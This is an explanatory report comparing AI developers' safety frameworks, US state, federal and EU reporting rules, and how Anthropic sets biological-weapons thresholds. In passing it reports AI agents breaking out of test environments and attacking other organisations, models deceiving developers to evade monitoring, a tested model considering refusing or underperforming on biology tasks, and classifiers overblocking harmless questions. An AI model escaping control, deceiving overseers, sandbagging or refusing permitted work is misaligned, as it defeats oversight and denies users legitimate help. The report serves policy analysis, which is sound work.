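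### Reports by outside assessors at OpenAI

Other organisations may soon provide some information about OpenAI's internal models. OpenAI signed agreements with four in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

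Apollo plans two public reports. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

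These terms are stricter than anything in the Preparedness Framework, where outside testing depends on whether OpenAI thinks it is warranted. But they cover only a four-month pilot, and Mowshowitz argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appears to be 3.1, published on 17 April. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are levels of capability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company does nothing to reduce it. For example, version 3.0 set a level for weapons at which a model helps people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

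Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, had separate levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. Misuse covered weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, reports that the company has since merged AI research and misalignment into one domain. The company has also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, presumably for capabilities that deserve attention before they become critical. The analysis praises these levels and a stricter security standard, but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. Google DeepMind issued press releases for earlier updates, but for this one it added a note to its post about version 3.0 instead.

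The company runs early-warning evaluations to find out whether a model is near a critical level. These have to trigger below that level, because a model can keep improving between rounds of tests and might otherwise pass the level weeks before a test detects it. In the post on version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) added a broader assessment, in which staff look for risks systematically, analyse the model's capabilities as a whole and decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable.

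Before releasing a model that reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a detailed argument that safeguards have made the risk manageable. In 2025 it extended this practice to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach a critical level for AI research. This goes further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose only specific requirement for a model that reaches High for self-improvement is tighter security. But Google DeepMind's safety cases are internal documents, and outsiders may never see them.

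Google DeepMind also said in its 2025 text that it aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The information may include details of the model, test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality.

This is narrower than a promise to report every model that reaches a critical level. If a model reaches the level for cyberattacks and Google DeepMind concludes that its safeguards are adequate, the risk is no longer "unmitigated", and this passage gives the company no reason to inform anyone. A government might most want to check such cases, but it would hear only about those in which Google DeepMind thinks its safeguards have failed or do not yet exist.

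### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA

The other large American developers have shorter policies. METR compared them as they stood in December 2025, and some may have changed since.

Meta starts by listing catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and describes scenarios that could lead to each. A model reaches the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, and Meta promises to stop development if it cannot mitigate the risk. The policy covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not AI research.

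The word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on what else is available. If a competitor has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta's model may not meet it. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could allow the whole industry to weaken its standards. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons partly avoids this problem by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021.

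Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk in three areas: weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. It describes the levels in words to stay flexible while assessment methods are still developing. In its 2025 policy, it committed to publishing a model's risk classification and information about the relevant evaluations, except for hazardous or commercially sensitive details. Publishing the classification lets readers see the company's conclusion as well as its scores.

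Amazon also tracks automated AI research, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. When a model crosses one of Amazon's thresholds, the team that builds the model must apply safeguards. METR found conditions under which Amazon would halt deployment but none under which it would halt development. In its 2025 policy, Amazon promises to provide information about safety evaluations, in documents such as model cards, when it launches a frontier model.

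xAI relies more than most on numerical benchmarks, and its 2025 policy is unusual in mentioning a measure of AI research automation. Among the information that xAI may publish is the share of its code, or of proposed changes to its code, that its models write. "May" commits the company to nothing, but the policy at least names a quantity that people could track.

The chipmaker NVIDIA judges each model by its capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Its list of risks includes large-scale unlawful discrimination, which most other frameworks leave out. METR found no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's framework, so outsiders can't tell from it how capable a model must be before NVIDIA acts.

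### Which developers have not published a framework?

Besides those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and these five companies, METR's list of published frameworks includes frameworks from G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and the American start-up Magic. As of December 2025, the most prominent developers missing from the list were Mistral AI of France and every large Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

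Zhipu.ai promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but none of the three is on METR's list of companies with published frameworks. In December 2024, a group of Chinese companies that included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu.ai signed domestic safety commitments, which are general principles without capability thresholds. The closest Chinese equivalent to a framework comes from a research institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a detailed *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It proposes thresholds for developers in general, and no company has to follow it.

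### How the promises compare

The table compares Anthropic's policy with the two from OpenAI and the one from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's entries on documents and timing, and in the last three rows, reflect what the company wrote in 2025.

| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
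|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks tracked** | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| **Document promised** | Risk Report | Test results and reasons for deployment; internal Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Model Report; details in a system card or similar document | Internal safety case; information for governments in some cases |
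| **Timing** | Every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for some riskier models | Internal reports before deployment; no date for publication | At launch; decision on an update every 6 months | Safety case before release; no deadline for informing governments |
| **Who receives it** | Public, staff and sometimes outside reviewers | Public for results; Safety Advisory Group for internal reports | Public for the details; authorities where the law requires | Company reviewers; governments if a risk is material and unmitigated |
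| **What may be withheld** | Material removed for legal, commercial, safety, privacy or other reasons, but each redaction must be disclosed | Anything "where necessary", such as to protect safety or intellectual property | No general rule on redaction | Confidential and sensitive information |
| **Internal models** | Yes, if Anthropic finds a significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research | Tested if they are a substantial advance; publication uncertain | Some, for risks from evading oversight | Safety case for large-scale use at a critical level for AI research |

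Many of the differences in vocabulary are unimportant. High, Tier 2 and Critical Capability Level are all names for capability thresholds. OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel documents in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy.

The event that triggers a report affects what a company must publish. If Anthropic used a powerful new model internally for eight months and never released it, it would have to publish at least one Risk Report in that time. The report would have to cover the model if Anthropic had concluded that the model posed significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the same situation, the Preparedness Framework would allow OpenAI to test the model, write a Capabilities Report and publish nothing. Google DeepMind might write a safety case, also without publishing it. Anthropic's promise is the strongest of the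 three, though it depends on Anthropic's own judgement of the model.

It also matters which risks each company sets thresholds for. Astra reached OpenAI's highest level because of its skill at cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind also has thresholds for them. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so an equally skilled model would not cross an Anthropic threshold for that reason alone.

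OpenAI also makes a firmer commitment than Anthropic to hold a model back. It promises not to deploy a model it rates High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, whatever its competitors do. If a competitor acts recklessly, OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but only within limits. Anthropic now commits to delay only when particular conditions hold in the rest of the industry. However, OpenAI's chief executive decides what counts as a sufficient reduction in risk, and the public may see only a redacted account of the reasons.

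## What does the law require companies to report?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York, Illinois and the European Union have similar rules. These rules require companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risks, but none appears to require them to state how much of their AI research is automated.

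SB 53 was a compromise that followed Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as requiring transparency rather than imposing regulatory control.

### Who SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, available in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

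A start-up with an enormous model and little revenue must therefore publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so the start-up would apparently face no fine for ignoring those duties.

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Automated AI research is not on this list, so it matters under the law only as a possible cause of one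 of these three things.

### What the framework must contain

A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company:

- uses national and international standards and industry best practice;
- defines capability thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them;
- applies safeguards based on those assessments;
- reviews the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
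- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updates the framework, and decides when a changed model needs new disclosures;
- protects the weights of unreleased models;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure internally that staff follow these processes;
- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

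The law does not specify any tests or any values at which a company must act, so a company could describe every threshold in words rather than numbers and still cover every required item.

SB 53 does make a company's own promises enforceable, because the state can penalise a large developer that breaks its framework. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the first section, promised in its framework to publish every quarter the share of its code that its model writes. Dropping the 70% figure would then break the law. Larkfield could still remove the promise by changing the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

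This gives companies a reason to promise less. If Larkfield commits to a quarterly figure, it risks a penalty each time it misses one, while a competitor that never mentions the subject risks no penalty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A claim about AI-written code probably falls outside that rule unless the company uses it to make a point about safety.

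### What a transparency report must state

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

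"Deploy" means making a model available to someone outside the company, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Internal use therefore never triggers a transparency report, even if the model writes most of the company's code for a year.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

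### The summaries of risk from internal use

Research automation happens inside companies, so the most relevant duty in SB 53 covers internal use of frontier models. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. It can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing.

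These summaries are confidential. Companies submit them through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the law exempts them from public records requests. Cal OES must also restrict access to staff who need the information. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the removal of that requirement among the changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that such documents might contain information that could threaten public safety.

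Larkfield might have to mention that its model writes 70% of its code if its own assessment treated that as a source of catastrophic risk. But its summary could also state that "our engineers make extensive use of AI agents, and we judge the risk to be low", because SB 53 doesn't require a figure. The duty covers "any assessment", so what the state receives depends on what the company decided to assess. The company writes its own framework, though it must explain there how it assesses internal risk, which makes it hard to assess nothing at all.

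Anthropic's policy is stricter here in that it requires public Risk Reports to cover internal models the company considers significantly riskier than earlier ones. California receives confidential summaries more often, but has no influence over what they measure.

### Incidents and penalties

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
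- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

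CalMatters reports that advocates of regulation want a lower reporting threshold, so that companies have to report more incidents like this summer's hackings. Deception is the only type of incident that can be reportable when no one is harmed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they caused no reported deaths or injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the process and this deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

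Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined incident information. The law doesn't require a similar report on the internal-use summaries, so the public might never learn even how many companies mentioned automated research.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, and only the attorney general can bring the case. For a company that barely qualifies as large, each fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law also protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general. Such an employee could reveal that a company is ignoring its framework, but could not make the company collect a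 figure that the framework doesn't mention.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely, but companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers. Since the law uses the same kind of framework and the same idea of catastrophic risk, it doesn't appear to require companies to report a figure for research automation either.

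According to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, Illinois' SB 315 introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Neither of the other two states requires these of developers so far. An auditor may see internal records that the public cannot. However, a compliance audit checks whether a company met its obligations, so if neither the law nor the company's framework requires it to measure automation, the auditor has nothing to check on that subject. If Larkfield had put its limit of 5 defects per 100 reviewed changes in its framework, the auditor could check it.

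OpenAI supports turning these three state laws into a national one. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* cites them as evidence of "a meaningful consensus" on the core elements of frontier safety.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can comply with these rules. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the Act. The European Commission can fine those that don't up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

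A company that signs must write a framework and, for each model, a Safety and Security Model Report. It sends both to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. The Model Report must describe the model and how the company developed it, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, document the company's tests and safeguards, and include any reports from outside evaluators. The company normally submits it by the time the model goes on the European market. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

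The Code comes closer than the American laws to requiring companies to report on research automation. In a Model Report, companies must describe how they use the model and expect to use it, including in developing, overseeing and evaluating models. The Code also requires companies to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and names models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems as one possible source of that risk.

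Larkfield would therefore have to tell the AI Office that its model helps build the next one. It would not have to state that the share is 70%, or report when it rises to 90%, unless the change affected its assessment of the risk. The Code is also designed for models that companies put on the market, so if Larkfield kept its best model for its own researchers, it might never have to submit a Model Report on it.

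The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The 5-day rule covers many cases in which nobody is hurt, and California's definition leaves out most of them. Companies must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

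The EU requires more detail than SB 53, but the public sees less. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that SB 53 requires public disclosure, while the EU requires disclosure directly to regulators. Under the EU's Code, a company must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Numbers, narratives and secrets

The table sorts the main duties under SB 53 and the Code by the kind of information each requires.

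| Duty | Number or narrative? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | Narrative; a company may add numerical thresholds | The framework, with redactions |
| SB 53 transparency report | Narrative, with summaries of results that need not include scores | The report, with redactions |
| SB 53 summary of risk from internal use | Narrative | Nothing |
| SB 53 incident report | A date and a short narrative | At most, anonymised and combined information once a year |
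| EU framework | Narrative, plus estimates of when the company's models will reach a higher level of risk | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| EU Model Report | Narrative and test results | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| EU incident report | Dates and a narrative | Normally nothing |

The laws are precise about computing power, revenue, deadlines and fines, but they let companies decide most of what to measure. California's internal-use summaries and the EU's Model Reports are the documents most likely to discuss research automation, but they are also among those the public is least likely to read.

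*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early but leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, so that later laws can draw on that evidence. Singer and colleagues think much depends on early choices, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how the state sorts through incident reports.

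They also write that California will need to respond to recursive self-improvement, which they define as AI fully automating AI research, potentially with explosive results. This is where the argument for SB 53 is weakest. A law meant to generate evidence generates little about automation if companies can choose not to measure it. (The authors know the system from several sides. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.)

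### What California may add

On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations for a much stricter law. He had ordered them in September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. According to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026), under the recommendations the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to improve AI.

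The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* that the deadline for reporting serious incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. The newspaper also reports that companies would have to disclose the computing resources they devote to automated research.

That last requirement would produce a number. If Larkfield's agents ran experiments on 4,000 of its 10,000 chips, it could report 40%, and the state could see whether the share was rising. The law would still need to define automated research. Otherwise, one company might count an experiment that a person designed and an agent only launched, while another might not.

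Newsom has already signed two related bills, and his order told state agencies to implement them quickly. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. These laws help create a supply of auditors, and the recommendations would give them much more work.

The recommendations are not law. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that they were going to the state legislature, which was due back on 7 December, and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. Wiblin argues that California can act faster than Congress because its governor and legislature broadly agree, and he considers a court challenge a bigger danger to the plan than a federal law that overrides it.

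### What Congress is considering

The federal bill closest to covering research automation is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Like SB 53, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations.

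Trahan released an outline of a revised version on 19 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Companies might then have to report on automation in its own right, rather than as a possible cause of some other catastrophe. The full text has not been released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it isn't clear whether companies would have to report a number or could describe their automation in words.

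Under the revision, the bill would no longer override stricter state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a smaller bill that two House members announced in August, is more specific about what evaluators could request. It would let federal evaluators ask for a company's internal metrics on AI-assisted development. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that these include estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and the methods behind the estimates. Larkfield's 70% figure would be an obvious one to request. But companies would take part in the evaluations voluntarily, so the bill would not require them to provide any of this information.

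Two stronger proposals followed, the draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Both, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would also require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and release public reports on new models. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk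 of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Automated research is not among those grounds, although Anthropic's own policy has a threshold for it.

The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. That seems a fair reading of the part on stopping models, since every federal agency except the Commerce Department would lose any power to suspend one. The reporting duties, though, would be new at the federal level.

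OpenAI also wants a federal law, and has called for "shared measures for tracking progress toward recursive self-improvement" in a post on AI policy. Both companies therefore support some mandatory reporting, but a federal requirement may take a while to pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and President Donald Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry.

### The White House accord

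Trump's alternative is a voluntary accord that he signed in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force now wants frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Outsiders could easily check whether a company has hired one. Whether the auditor or the public will see any figures on research automation probably depends on what the company agrees to.

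## How are thresholds for weapons and cyber capabilities set?

None of these laws defines how dangerous a model must be before a company has to act. For weapons and cyberattacks, most companies describe what a model could help someone do, then use tests and expert opinion to judge whether a particular model fits that description.

### From a feared harm to a threshold

A company setting a weapons threshold has to decide whom the model would help, what they would be making, and how much difference the help must make.

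Microsoft's risk levels, which METR reproduces, combine the first two. A model is a medium risk if it gives an expert with a PhD some help in developing a known weapon. It is a high risk if it gives that expert meaningful help with a new weapon, or gives someone with an ordinary science education meaningful help with a known one. It is a critical risk if it gives the expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new weapon, or makes it much easier for someone with little skill to make a known one. Helping less skilled people is rated a higher risk, presumably because there are far more of them.

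OpenAI and Anthropic both use fixed baselines. OpenAI compares models with the tools of 2021, and for new weapons Anthropic compares them with the best AI models of 2023. The frameworks are less precise about how far a model must exceed the baseline to cross a threshold, and they usually use a word such as "significantly" or "meaningful".

Some of this vagueness is deliberate, because a precise list of the abilities weapon-makers lack would help them. Meta withholds the details of its threat scenarios for this reason, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of 2025 policies. Anthropic kept a list of specific capabilities of concern and shared it only with selected organisations. Outsiders may therefore see a vaguer threshold than the one staff use. The EU's Code of Practice requires risk tiers to be measurable, and it is not clear that "significantly help" meets that requirement.

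### Ruling a capability out, and showing that it is present

Suppose making a certain weapon takes ten difficult steps, and a test covers one of them. If a model fails the test, the company can rule out that it could take someone through the whole project, but passing shows only that it can manage that one step.

Anthropic runs two tests of biological design with Dyno Therapeutics, and describes success at each as "necessary but insufficient" evidence of the wider ability. Demonstrating the wider ability would require something close to building a weapon, which nobody will do for a test. Companies instead run uplift trials, in which people plan an attack on paper with the model's help and experts grade the plans. These trials are small. In one of Anthropic's, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet.

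Ruling out a capability through testing also has a weakness, because a model can have the capability and still fail the test. Anthropic removes most of the model's refusals before testing, but the modified model still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

A test is saturated when models routinely pass it, so companies can no longer use it to rule out a capability. On one test of virology questions with images, human experts averaged 0.221 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.57, so another pass gives Anthropic almost no information. The company can either assume that the capability is present or gather more realistic evidence and make a judgement.

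In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons, so as a precaution it released the model with stronger safeguards, according to a summary of its *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). The company has since moved further towards judgement. It now puts less emphasis on a yes-or-no answer for each threshold and more on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

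### Anthropic's threshold for known weapons

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, CB-1, covers AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, from June, the company treats the model as having reached CB-1. (The two are the same model. Fable 5 is the public version with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 goes only to vetted partners.)

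Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses the CB-1 threshold, but its testers found that Mythos 5 gave specific, usable information that could save even experts substantial time. Earlier models already had the safeguards that CB-1 calls for, including classifiers and protection against theft of the weights, so keeping them was the safer choice.

Automated tests provided supporting evidence. For each test, Anthropic sets a score that it considers notable. The table shows these scores for Mythos 5 and for Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed in September.

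| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221 | 0.56 | 0.58, on an updated version |
| Evading the checks that gene-synthesis companies make | Success for all 10 test cases | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

These scores depend on more than a model's capability, which is a good reason for Anthropic not to let them decide. Mythos 5 missed the cut-off on the first long task, although the less capable Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic found that the newer model wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks. When Anthropic updated the test with images, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, reversing their order even though neither model had changed.

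Anthropic plans to drop the gene-synthesis test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in practice. The test's definition of a "high concern" result also changed. In June, a model needed to evade every screening method in at least one of the ten cases. By September, it had to meet every criterion, on every method, in all ten.

### How Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons

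CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, has caused more argument. Until May 2026, it covered models that could significantly help threat actors create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the old wording as focused on moderately resourced teams with expert support.

Anthropic narrowed this threshold on 26 May. Under the current wording of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A well-resourced team could then use the model to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

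Suppose a model raises such a team's chance of success from 5% to 15% by speeding up its work and catching mistakes, but the team still needs its leading specialist. That is significant help, so the model would probably have met the old threshold, but it does not meet the new one.

*Claude Opus 4.8*, a critique of that model's system card, correctly calls the new threshold strictly harder to pass. A model that can replace a top specialist also helps significantly, but a model can help significantly without being able to replace anyone. The critique also objects to Anthropic calling the change a clarification in the system card, when the policy more accurately says that it "revises" the threshold.

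Anthropic argues that scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to new weapons, so a threshold should mark the point at which AI removes that barrier. The new wording also gives testers something definite to compare the model with. But if expertise is only one of several serious barriers, a model could greatly lower the others without ever reaching CB-2.

Anthropic released the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 two days after the revision, and decided against a new round of evaluations because the model did not advance the company's frontier. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions that decision. Opus 4.8 had outscored Mythos Preview on two of the biological tests, and the threshold had just changed.

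### Why Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached it

Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic published its judgement of Mythos 5, which it placed near the border of CB-2.

The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

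This suggests that the model compensated for missing expertise, which is what CB-2 is about. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how the same people would have done without it, and six teams is a very small sample.

Anthropic cited poor judgement and a lack of original ideas as evidence against this. Mythos 5 recombined published work well but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and carried on anyway. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also expected the model to do worse in practice than in tests, as it has often seen with software.

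Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also wrote that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. This closely resembles the 5%-to-15% case above, and Mythos 5 might well have crossed the early May version of the threshold.

The company added safeguards anyway. New classifiers in Fable 5 pass advanced biology questions to a weaker model, and vetted researchers can apply to use Mythos 5 instead. The classifiers also caught harmless questions from ordinary users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August Anthropic had cut the number of blocks in biology by about 85% to reduce these false alarms, though it still barred work, such as virology and toxicology, that an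 attacker could also use.

A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold would therefore have changed little about access to the model, but Anthropic would probably have had to report that it was falling short of its own recommendation. It recommends that at CB-2 even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to obtain a model's dangerous capabilities, for example by stealing its weights. Anthropic admitted that a determined state could have a significant chance of doing so with Mythos 5.

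*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels below CB-2, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. These levels would suit a model like Mythos 5, because Anthropic would have to commit in advance to the safeguards it added voluntarily this time.

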